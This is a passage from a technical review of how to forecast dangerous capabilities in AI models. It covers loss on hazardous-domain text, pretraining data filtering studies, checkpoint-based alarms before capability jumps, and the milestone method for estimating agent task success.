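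Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, tested this formula on 528 models trained on six collections of text, some entirely code and others with almost none. They then trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each collection, with 20 times the compute of the largest models in the fit. The fitted curves generally extrapolated well to these larger models.

When models of the same size trained on different collections were compared, κ was always between 0.88 and 1.13. The relationship between one model's losses on two kinds of text was more curved. Among models trained on little or no code, further reductions in loss on English text came with smaller and smaller reductions in loss on code, and the predicted floor for code loss was much higher than for models trained on code. If a developer's training text contains very little virology, the loss on virology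 papers might level off in the same way.

The loss on correct answers to multiple-choice questions usually curved in the opposite direction, with κ below 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such questions depend on rare parts of the training text, which models learn only when they are larger or late in training. A straight line drawn through the results of small models would then underestimate the improvement.

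They also tested the method in a case where a developer has trained many models on one collection of text but only eight small ones on a new collection. A scaling law translated from the old collection explained about 99% of the variation in loss across a full set of 88 models trained on the new one. A law fitted to the eight models alone explained between 45% and 98%, depending on the collection.

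They then used the same approach to predict a large model's loss on the correct answers to several tests. The errors below are percentages of the true loss, averaged over five new collections.

| Test | Predicted from training loss on the old collection | Predicted from loss on the same test | Predicted from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% |
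| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% |

Training loss was a slightly better predictor than compute on three of the four tests. Loss on the test itself was sometimes a much worse predictor, probably because its noise affects both sides of the comparison. Loss on a large body of specialist text should be less noisy. The forecasts also depend on estimates of the floors, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues think are the most likely cause of failure beyond a factor of 20.

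#### Training data and the position of the line

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints to find what determines the relationship between two losses. Some checkpoints came from Mamba, a design quite unlike the transformers behind most language models. Changing the training text substantially shifted the curve relating the two losses, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or the model's design usually had only a small effect, and changing the model's size or the training settings had almost none.

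An evaluator could therefore use the curve from earlier models as a baseline. If a new model's virology loss is lower than expected from its general loss, the developer may have added virology text or changed the training mixture in some other way, but an outside evaluator would not know which. The evaluator would also need to keep the comparison texts fixed, since Lourie and colleagues found that changing the validation text can reverse which training collection looks better.

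Mamba never did better than chance on ARC Challenge, but its loss on the correct answers still followed a predictable curve, and the formula fitted it as well as it did on other tests. This makes the loss a useful early measurement, but the curve did not show when Mamba would begin to do better than chance.

### From domain losses to task scores

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, made two-stage forecasts using loss averaged over five kinds of text: mathematics, code, scientific papers, Wikipedia and general web pages. They trained 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters, then predicted the scores of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which used about 5 and 10 times as much compute as the largest of the 12. On six benchmarks, the predictions were within 5% of the true score for the smaller model and 10% for the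 larger. They fitted the loss-to-score line only to checkpoints that scored at least 5 points above chance, so they needed some models that had begun to succeed, as other two-stage forecasts do.

The average loss worked less well when they varied the proportions of general text and code. A model trained on more code may get better at code and worse at general text, leaving the average unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore predicted a separate loss for each domain,

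domain loss = ((G + Q)/a)^x × (G/b)^y × (Q/c)^z,

where G is the compute spent on general text, Q is the compute spent on code, and the other letters are constants. A small neural network then converted the five domain losses into a test score.

They fitted this to models with up to 1 billion parameters and one with 3 billion, trained on text that was between 0% and 50% code. They then predicted the scores of 3-billion-parameter models trained on other mixtures and of one 7-billion-parameter model. Most errors were below 10%, but those on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, were between 20% and 30%. TriviaQA scores had risen from below 12 to above 28 as models grew from under 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, and too few models were in that range to show the shape of the rise.

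Splitting the average loss into five domain losses did not help when every model had the same training mixture. The five losses rose and fell together, so the split added no information, and the forecasts were much worse because there were five losses to predict instead of one. In a series of models trained on the same text, an evaluator might therefore learn little from the loss on virology papers beyond what the general loss shows. The virology loss should be more informative when the developer changes the mixture.

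The formula also stops giving a sensible prediction if a developer removes all the text from a hazardous domain, because Q becomes zero. Chen and colleagues tested it only on code and general text, where the smaller share was often a tenth or more of the total. Hazardous text is likely to be a far smaller share.

### What domain loss can miss

#### Familiarity with a field's prose

A virology paper is mostly ordinary English, citations, statistics and standard phrases. If only one token in fifty depends on knowledge of virology, a model that improved by one nat on those tokens would lower its average loss by 0.02 nats. Learning the format of journal articles could easily lower it by more.

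Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, measured loss on papers about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and tried to separate knowledge of a field from familiarity with the format of its papers. They trained every model on general scientific papers prepared in the same way as the specialist ones, so even a model trained without virology papers would have learned the format. They also built models in which they could switch off the part that had specialised in one field. Doing so raised loss mainly on a small number of specialist tokens, which suggests that evaluators should look at those tokens separately.

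Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any text mostly by learning general features of language, and that knowledge of the field accounts for a growing share of the improvement as models get larger. If so, the early part of the trend in virology loss mainly reflects learning English, and extending it may not forecast gains in virology knowledge.

A model that has learned the facts may still be unable to use them. Papers describe what other people did, often without the mistakes and corrections, and predicting such a description is different from planning an experiment or finding out why one failed.

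#### Memorised and duplicated text

If 5% of an evaluator's text also appeared in the training data, and memorising it reduced a model's loss on those passages from 2 nats to 0.1, the average loss would fall by 0.095 nats without any improvement in the model's understanding. That is nearly twice the 0.05-nat error in the earlier two-stage example.

Keeping the same text for several years makes this problem worse, because published papers may enter the training data of later models. Replacing them with newer papers avoids this but makes models harder to compare. An evaluator could measure loss on both sets for a while, if someone can confirm that the newer papers were not in the training data.

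#### Small domains and the average

A developer who watches only the general loss could miss a large change in one field, just as the average loss in an earlier example didn't show the difference in arithmetic between two models. Hazardous fields may well be small enough for this to happen. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments, each specialist field supplied about 40 million of the 16 billion training tokens, or 0.25%.

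### Language models trained without the hazardous text

Researchers can remove a field from a model's training text and check whether the model's loss and task performance in that field get worse together. Rathi and Radford did this with medicine instead of a hazardous field because they could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They trained one set of models without any documents that a classifier labelled medical, and for others they removed or ignored only the medical tokens.

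For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, removing medical documents from the training data raised the loss on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute, and removing individual tokens raised it to that of one trained with about 1/7,000. Both filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, while scores in unrelated subjects hardly changed. When the models wrote their own answers to health questions, the token-filtered model, which had the higher loss, also did much worse, answering correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One of the models wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", which shows that a model can use a field's vocabulary without understanding it.

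This is good evidence that a large difference in domain loss can accompany a large difference in ability, but the researchers could compare the two only at the largest size. They also note that one of their filtering methods acts directly on the loss for medical tokens, which may make loss look more sensitive than it otherwise would.

Roland and colleagues studied fields closer to the real concern but measured only loss. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated what fraction of its training an unfiltered model needed to reach the same loss as the filtered model. A ratio of 0.6 means that the filtered model predicts the text as well as the unfiltered one did after 60% of its training.

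As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the fields the researchers had removed and stayed small on the others. Roland and colleagues call loss a strong predictor of task performance but accept that it "may not give a complete picture". *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) similarly uses loss on biology articles to judge how much biology a model trained on Wikipedia has failed to learn.

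Other researchers have measured test scores instead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had removed text about biology that could be used for harm. These models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about that biology. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that removing text about weapons from the training data cut accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline.

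These tests also measure ability imperfectly. On the original version of the benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, close to the 50% at which they had stopped training their unfiltered model. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. If models can score well on a test without knowing the subject, a weak relationship between domain loss and test scores could be due to flaws in the test.

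When O'Brien and colleagues also gave the models passages containing the answers, the filtered models did well. Domain loss measures what a model has learned during training, so high domain loss could be falsely reassuring if the model can search for the information it lacks.

### Protein models trained without viral data

The most direct comparison of domain loss and ability comes from protein language models. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which researchers write as a string of letters. These models learn to fill in hidden letters, and their loss measures how poorly they predict them.

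Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They measured the loss, the rank correlation between predicted mutation effects and laboratory results, and how well researchers could identify which parts of a protein touch each other from a model's internal signals. The table compares the models trained without viral proteins to unfiltered models of the same size.

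| Measurement on viral proteins | 150 million parameters | 650 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Correlation with measured effects of mutations | No significant change | −0.068 | −0.124 |
| Precision in predicting contacts (percentage points) | −1.58 | −1.70 | −2.80 |

The loss also worsened in the two smaller model sizes, where mutation prediction did not fall significantly. Loss was therefore the more sensitive measurement, as an early indicator should be. But an evaluator could not have inferred from a difference in loss between two small models that they differed in their ability to predict mutations.

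The two measurements agreed better within particular groups of proteins. Among families with enough test data, one family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the rise in loss at 3 billion parameters. It was also the only family on which mutation prediction clearly got worse. Loss on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats, so a general average would have shown little. Loss on a narrow body of text may therefore be more informative than the average over a whole field.

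Further training on viral proteins restored both the loss and the ability to predict mutations, though a few mutation tests did not recover completely. In the two largest models, mutation prediction returned to the unfiltered level before the loss did on the slowest-recovering group of viral proteins. The loss recovered sooner on other groups. An evaluator who relied on the loss for the slowest group could have concluded that the models still lacked the ability after it had returned.

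Users can train an open model further, so any measurement made at release may stop being accurate. Rathi and Radford also used further training to bring their filtered models' loss on medical text back to the unfiltered level, but did not report whether exam scores recovered too. O'Brien and colleagues measured test scores while training models further on text about the removed subject. Their filtered models resisted this training for much longer than models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after pretraining.

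Loss on a hazardous domain also depends on more than whether the training set included similar data. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's median perplexity was 3.2 for cellular proteins available before its release, 5.3 for cellular proteins that appeared afterwards and 15.3 for viral proteins. The newer cellular proteins could not have been in the training data, yet the model predicted them far better than the viral ones. A high loss may therefore mean that a field is unlike most of the training data, so evaluators should be careful about comparing loss levels across fields.

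Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and training data. All the models had the same design and fewer training steps than the original models of that design. The results may differ for other protein models, and they are even weaker evidence about language models, whose tasks involve planning and writing as well as prediction.

### Use as a formal warning sign

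None of these studies reports a developer or institute using loss on hazardous text as a formal warning sign. UK AI Security Institute staff worked on both the protein study and O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, but both projects were research into filtering. Describing Roland and colleagues' method, Anthropic notes that the evaluations measured next-token prediction rather than performance on real tasks, and that it has not applied the method to any Claude model. O'Brien and colleagues found that the AI companies that had mentioned filtering harmful text did not explain precisely how they judged whether it had worked.

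A formal threshold would require someone to decide which loss should trigger action. Maiwald and colleagues did not try to convert their measurements into an estimate of biological risk, and they note that no benchmark yet exists for doing so with protein models. Without one, an evaluator could still compare a model's domain loss with that of earlier models and run more tests if it fell unexpectedly.

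## Answer likelihood across the checkpoints of one training run

Developers can also measure a model during training, using checkpoints saved at regular intervals, often every thousand steps. A step is one update of the model's parameters on a batch of text. If the probability of a correct answer rises across checkpoints, developers may be able to forecast when the model will start to pass a test and prepare safeguards before the run ends.

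### How one run differs from a series of models

Both the number of parameters and the amount of training text usually grow across a series of finished models, but only the text grows within one run. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the loss in a single run therefore approaches E + A/N^α instead of the floor E, and its curve levels off sooner than the curve across model sizes. The curve for one run can help forecast the end of that run, but not the results of a larger model.

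Each checkpoint inherits its parameters from the one before, so measurements from different checkpoints are not independent. If a model picks up a peculiarity early, all the later checkpoints may share it. Accuracy can also fall during training. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell at every size except the largest, which had 410 million parameters.

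The end of the curve depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start of a run and then lower it gradually, and the loss tends to fall further as the rate comes down. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the schedule for an open model with 7 billion parameters. The rate peaked at step 2,000 and then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak at about step 1.4 million. By step 80,000 it had fallen only about 1%, so the checkpoints up to that point reveal almost nothing about the effect of lowering it. The developers also stretched the second half of the schedule to train on 5.93 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion, so a forecast based on the original plan would have assumed that training ended too early.

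One way to remove the effect of the learning-rate schedule is to copy the model during training and lower the learning rate on each copy. Shen and colleagues did this at 14 points in the training of a one-billion-parameter model, lowering the rate over 5 billion more tokens. Each copy then showed roughly how the model would have turned out if the run had ended there. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) describes the simpler precaution of using the same learning rate for all checkpoints when an experiment trains several of them further on new material.

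### A monitoring procedure

A developer could monitor a run as follows:

1. Before training starts, choose a fixed set of questions, each with a correct answer and the wrong answers that models tend to prefer.
2. At each checkpoint, use teacher forcing to measure the log-likelihood of every answer, always with the same prompt format.
3. Subtract the log-likelihood of the strongest wrong answer from that of the correct one. The model passes the question when this margin is above zero.
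4. Fit a curve to the margin and extend it to the planned end of the run, with an error band.
5. Raise an alarm if the upper edge of the band is above zero at any point before the run ends.

The wrong answers matter because, as on any multiple-choice test, the correct one can become much more probable without overtaking them.

The numbers below are invented. The model fails the question at all four checkpoints.

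| Step | Log-likelihood of the correct answer | Log-likelihood of the strongest wrong answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | −6.5 | −2.5 | −4.0 |
| 40,000 | −5.7 | −2.4 | −3.3 |
| 80,000 | −4.9 | −2.3 | −2.6 |
| 160,000 | −4.1 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

The margin improves by 0.7 nats each time the number of steps doubles. If that continues, it will reach zero at about step 1.05 million. Suppose the run will end at step 1.4 million and the true improvement could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8 nats per doubling. The model would then start to pass somewhere between steps 830,000 and 1.44 million. At step 160,000, a developer who required the whole range of predicted final margins to be above zero would not raise an alarm, but one who required only the upper end to be above zero would. Using the upper end is safer for a dangerous capability, but it causes more false alarms. If each of 1,000 questions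 had a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, there would be about 50 in a run where the model never started to pass any of them.

The error band has to reflect how much the result would vary if the developer repeated the run, but repeating it is usually too expensive. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters, ten that differed only in their random starting values and ten that differed only in the order of the training text. The variation in scores between these runs correlated closely with the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A developer can therefore roughly estimate how noisy a test is from neighbouring checkpoints.

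Their results also favour tracking likelihood rather than accuracy. They divided the spread of scores between models by the noise within one run. On the MBPP programming exercises this ratio was 2.0 for the pass rate and 41.8 for the likelihood of the reference programs. On GSM8K the ratios were 1.2 and 7.0, respectively. Averaging each model's last few checkpoints improved forecasts of a larger model on 20 of 30 benchmarks. Some tests are too unstable to be worth tracking. OLMo 3's developers dropped BoolQ because models kept switching between the more common answer and the less common one.

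### Forecasts along the training run of OLMo 3

Patel and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. Their proxy metrics are weighted averages of measurements taken while a model reads an expert's solution. For each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, they fitted a curve relating a proxy metric to accuracy on checkpoints up to step 80,000, then predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into the run. For comparison, they fitted one curve relating accuracy to the loss on web text and another relating it to the number of steps, which stands in for compute.

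The errors below are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | From the proxy metric | From loss | From compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
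| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

On average, the proxy metrics more than halved the error, from 0.059 and 0.055 to 0.024 on a scale of 0 to 1. But they gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues describe them as comparable on the other five, which overstates how well they did on ARC Easy and OpenBookQA.

The comparison also gave the metrics an advantage they would not have in a real forecast. The curves from the metric and from loss require a value for the final checkpoint, which the researchers appear to have measured on the finished model. The curve from compute requires only the number of steps. A developer at step 80,000 would have to forecast the metric or loss value, and any error would carry over into the predicted accuracy. The ten benchmarks are easy by current standards, and the method can work only if accuracy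 is already changing in the early checkpoints.

On six harder tests of mathematics, science and programming, the researchers extrapolated the metrics themselves and not the accuracy. They fitted the power law

metric at step t = a − b/t^c

to checkpoints up to step 350,000 and predicted the metric at step 1.3 million. The average error was 3% of the metric's range over the run. This shows that the metrics change smoothly, but not that they predict when the model will start to solve the problems. The researchers had chosen each metric from the 80 candidates because it extrapolated well in the early checkpoints, and a metric can pass that test without having anything to do with success. For accuracy on the harder tests, they checked only that the metrics rose along with it during later training. Any two quantities that both tend to rise during a run will show some correlation.

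### Progress before a sudden rise

Experiments on small networks clearly show that a model can be learning a task while its score stays flat. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early, stays near chance on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets them right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers studied grokking in networks that add numbers on a clock face. They took a finished network apart to work out how it did the sums, then designed measures of how far that mechanism had formed. The measures rose gradually throughout the flat stretch. But researchers usually derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, so the measures cannot be used to forecast an ability that nobody has yet seen a network acquire.

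The training loss can show none of this progress. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) found that 115 of 127 runs in one set contained a stretch in which the network's accuracy on held-out sums rose by at least 20 percentage points while its training loss did not fall. However, the criterion was defined after the results were known, and some cases used a refitted measure of accuracy.

The model's outputs can also show progress before the score does. In *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026), a transformer had to get 12 bits right to pass, and its pass rate lagged behind its accuracy on single bits, as with other exact-match answers. Single-bit accuracy and the model's certainty were both rising well before the pass rate reached 80%. The pass rate was also rising, so these signals came before the chosen threshold but not necessarily before the first successes.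 Certainty and accuracy rose together, which suggests that an evaluator might learn something from a model's confidence on questions whose answers nobody knows.

Even dating a jump is easier afterwards. Kangaslahti and colleagues locate its start at the step t where

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest. Here f is the quantity that jumps and Δ is a fixed number of steps. The formula finds the point where the change speeds up most, but it needs the value at t + Δ, by which time the jump has begun.

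### Forecasting the jump in each run

A useful alarm must go off before the jump and stay silent in runs without one. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured both properties in small language models. The ability was induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern by copying what came after it the first time. For example, if "Doctor Okafor" appears earlier in a text, the model can predict "Okafor" when "Doctor" appears again. Before models acquire this ability, they form a previous-token head, a component that attends to the token just before the current one.

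Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an invented language, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and other random choices. One alarm went off when the previous-token head's score reached 0.10. Howe counted the ability to use repetition as present once repetition improved the model's predictions by at least 2 nats at two checks in a row. The jumps in this ability came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the median alarm came 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the run. An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs just as accurately (both rank correlations were 0.977), but its median lead was only 50 steps, when the jump was already under way, even though Howe had picked the best threshold with hindsight.

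The improvement from repetition, measured as a difference in log-likelihood, rose slightly before the jump, but this early rise had almost no relationship with when the jump came (a rank correlation of −0.03). The warning came from a component inside the model rather than from answer likelihood.

To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 models that could not learn induction, either because their text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then published the rule, with a forecast interval 300 steps wide, before testing it on new runs. The jump fell inside the interval in all ten runs of a wider model trained on less repetitive text, and in nine of ten runs on a different invented language.

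Howe also designed a language to defeat the rule, in which looking at the previous token helps even when nothing repeats. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not learn induction. A stricter rule, which also required predictions on repeated text to have begun improving, gave no false alarms there and had a median lead of 1,900 steps. The stricter rule gave no false alarms in any of the 33 runs that could not learn the ability, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

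The fixed lead of 975 steps did not generalize. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and jump. The ratio of the jump step to the alarm step was steadier, at about 1.19 over 80 runs, so an alarm at step 10,000 would imply a jump near step 11,900. Howe published a range of 1.11 to 1.36 for this ratio before testing it at a new learning rate, and all five runs fell within it.

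These experiments are more careful than most because Howe committed to predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed. But Howe recorded the predictions in the project's own public repository rather than with an independent registry, and the experiments cover only one ability, in tiny models, on invented languages. In three families of public models with up to about a billion parameters, the previous-token head also formed before induction appeared, but each setting had only one run and the checkpoints were far apart. One OLMo 2 model had the head but not the ability after a billion tokens, and the next checkpoint Howe used came at 21 billion.

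The main obstacle to using the method for dangerous capabilities is that nobody knows which internal component, if any, forms before a model learns to plan a cyberattack. Companies also train their largest models only once and have no runs in which they deliberately blocked the ability, so they cannot measure how often an alarm would be false. Howe's earlier experiments on image recognition suggest that changing the training method can also make an alarm unreliable. One alarm gave 10,400 steps of warning on ordinary runs but far less when Howe altered the training.

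### Runs that never learn the ability

Howe's 30 runs all learned induction within a fairly narrow range of steps. Zhao and colleagues found that on other tasks some runs never succeed. They trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, using 200 random seeds at each model size. Above a minimum size, only some of the runs could do the longer sums, and the results formed two distinct groups. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy grew gradually with model size, although the most common result jumped suddenly.

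In another experiment, 80 six-layer models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules, only one of which gives correct English. Most models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on the test sentences, but some learned the other and scored zero. Such a split may not show up in training loss. In the MMLU experiment, the models fell into groups by their loss on the MMLU answers, but their training losses formed a single smooth cluster.

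This limits how much an error band from neighbouring checkpoints can show. If a run has missed an ability that most other runs would have learned, its neighbouring checkpoints might all score close to zero, with little variation. A forecast needs both the chance that a run learns the ability and the score if it does. For example, if 30% of runs learn an ability and score 90%, while the rest score zero, the average is 27%, which no individual run would get.

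The models that van der Wal and colleagues compared developed more regularly, with accuracy beginning to improve around step 1,000 regardless of size or seed. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and their loss had spiked during training, which would have warned a developer. But models that differed only in their seed agreed only moderately on individual questions, so an average over many questions is safer to monitor than a few important ones. On the harder tests, all the models scored no better than guessing, so the study cannot show whether difficult abilities develop as regularly as easy ones.

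### The break when post-training begins

A curve fitted during pretraining stops applying when the developer changes the training text or method. OLMo 3 went through midtraining, a short stage on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and worked questions, before its developers trained it to follow instructions and reason. *How2Everything* (2026), a study of step-by-step instructions collected from the web, reports scores on one benchmark at each stage.

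| Model (7 billion parameters) | One-fifth of the way through pretraining | End of pretraining | After midtraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 7.1 | 10.4 | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| OLMo 3 | 17.8 | 21.6 | 24.9 | 30.2 |

OLMo 2 gained 3.3 points over the last four-fifths of pretraining and almost 12 during midtraining. No curve fitted to its pretraining checkpoints would have predicted the midtraining gain. OLMo 3 gained less from midtraining, but its score barely moved between pretraining steps 283,000 and 566,000, then rose by four points by step 848,000, so a flat stretch does not mean that a model has reached its limit.

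Reasoning training can have a larger effect. Before post-training, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 43.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and a later reasoning version scored 96.2%. The test procedures differed, but prompt format alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, reinforcement learning sometimes brought a correct move on a hard puzzle into the model's top three when its probability had been below 5%. On other hard puzzles, it strengthened the wrong move that the model already preferred. A low likelihood for the right answer before post-training could therefore precede either a success or a more confident failure, which suggests one reason why earlier likelihoods can predict later success poorly.

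To allow for this, a developer could copy the model at intervals during pretraining and put each copy through a short version of the planned post-training. Shen and colleagues did this with 14 copies of their mathematics model and found that pretraining loss predicted its scores after reinforcement learning. Their chess results suggest measuring after reinforcement learning and not just after fine-tuning on examples, because pretraining loss predicted the final scores more closely than the scores after fine-tuning. Each copy needs extra compute, and the forecast holds only if the developer keeps the same post-training method. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models do better after fine-tuning if developers do not lower the learning rate during pretraining, so the checkpoint with the best loss may not be the best starting point.

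Once post-training has begun, a developer can fit a new curve to its checkpoints. Patel and colleagues fitted their metrics to the reasoning version of OLMo 3 up to post-training step 22,000 and predicted their values at step 40,000. The average error over five benchmarks was 3.8% of each metric's range, but it was 11% on AIME, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. The forecast extended to less than twice the number of steps used for fitting, and it again predicted the metrics rather than the number of problems the model would solve.

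## Combining subtask success rates into an end-to-end forecast

A task such as breaking into a network and copying its files takes dozens of actions, which makes it hard to turn likelihood into a success rate. Evaluators can get a smoother signal by splitting the task into subtasks. For example, an agent (a model with software that lets it run commands and use tools) may never complete the whole task but still complete the first two subtasks half the time.

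### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in 2024 to test for dangerous capabilities. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe how it works:

1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent has to reach in a fixed order.
2. For each milestone, prepare a state in which the earlier ones are already complete.
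3. Run the agent many times from each state and record how often it reaches the next milestone.
4. Multiply these success rates.

The product estimates end-to-end success, which means completing the whole task from the start without help:

P(task) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × … × P(Mn | Mn−1),

where P(M2 | M1) is the chance of reaching the second milestone once the first is complete.

The invented example below has five equally hard subtasks and five successive models.

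| Model | Success rate on each subtask | Success rate on the whole task | Chance of no success in ten whole-task runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.03% | 99.7% |
| B | 40% | 1% | 90% |
| C | 60% | 8% | 45% |
| D | 80% | 33% | 2% |
| E | 90% | 59% | 0.01% |

An evaluator who gave models A, B and C ten whole-task runs each might see no successes, even though the subtask rates would already show a clear trend. The log-odds of these rates, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by about 0.9 from each model to the next, and extending that line predicts subtask rates of 79% for D and 90% for E. Raising these to the fifth power gives whole-task forecasts of 31% and 60%. This is the same arithmetic as multiplying token probabilities, but subtask rates are available even when nobody can list the correct answers.

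Subtask rates also distinguish models with the same overall score. An agent that succeeds on four subtasks 95% of the time and on the fifth 10% of the time would complete the whole task 8% of the time, like model C. If the fifth rate rose to 60%, the overall rate would rise to 49%, so a forecaster should concentrate on that subtask. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests using milestones so that tests of dangerous capabilities can show gradual improvement.

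The method also gives more precise estimates. If p is the whole-task success rate and p_i the rate at milestone i, the variance of an estimate from N whole-task runs is

p(1 − p)/N,

and the variance of the milestone estimate, with N runs at each milestone, is approximately

p² × Σ (1 − p_i)/(N × p_i).

Højmark and colleagues prove that, with as many runs per milestone as whole-task runs, the milestone estimate never has higher variance than the whole-task estimate, provided the milestones together make up the task. The cost is similar, because each milestone run covers only part of the task. The gain is greatest when success is rare. With 100 whole-task runs of model A, the evaluator would see no successes 97% of the time and would otherwise estimate a rate of at least 1%, about 30 times the true rate. With 100 runs per milestone, the estimate would typically be between 0.02% and 0.05%.

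### Results on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, using GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and mathematics problems, and the researchers chose tasks in which each step depended on the one before. They ran the agent 100 times from the start of each task and 100 times at each milestone. Each run at a later milestone continued from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone.

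They scored the whole-task runs in two ways. Idealised grading required a correct answer at every milestone, in the right order, while outcome-based grading required only a correct final answer. All figures below are percentages.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of the estimate | Idealised grading | Outcome-based grading | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 |
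| Debugging program | 36.4 | 45.2 | 30 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Marathon pace | 17.6 | 23.2 | 20 | 25 | 0.0 |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6 | 75.3 | 72 | 76 | 13.8 |
| Secret Santa | 31.7 | 39.8 | 38 | 48 | 1.7 |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2 | 47.7 | 46 | 79 | 0.4 |
| Food sales | 76.9 | 84.4 | 73 | 95 | 5.5 |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8 | 32.8 | 27 | 29 | 1.7 |
| Freon volume | 55.6 | 64.9 | 58 | 91 | 0.2 |
| Double then double | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96 | 96 | 0.4 |

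Under idealised grading, the true success rate was outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. Under outcome-based grading, it was outside on seven of the ten tasks, and the estimate was too low on all ten. Two of the seven misses, Collatz sequence and marathon pace, were by less than two percentage points, which is within the noise of 100 runs. But on scavenger hunt and freon volume, the estimate was too low by 35 points or more.

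The two kinds of grading differ because an agent can reach the right final answer without following the planned route. In one mathematics problem, the researchers expected the model to work in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. The order of the milestones can also be arbitrary. Højmark and colleagues give the example of fixing several bugs in a large program, where a programmer could sensibly start with any of them. The method is better suited to a task like downloading a program, creating a Bitcoin wallet and then generating an address for it, because these steps are hard to do in any other order. The researchers had picked highly sequential tasks, which should suit the method, so the underestimate is probably worse for open-ended work such as a real cyberattack.

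The prepared states caused the one miss under idealised grading. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone of the agent script task, and their work was poor, so the runs at the second milestone started from bad positions. When the researchers used a human-written solution as the starting point instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, against a measured rate of 1%. A tidy human solution may make the next subtask easier than the agent's own files would, or harder if the agent would have chosen a different approach. Starting from the agent's own successful runs avoids this problem, but there may be only a few.

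### Expert best-of-N

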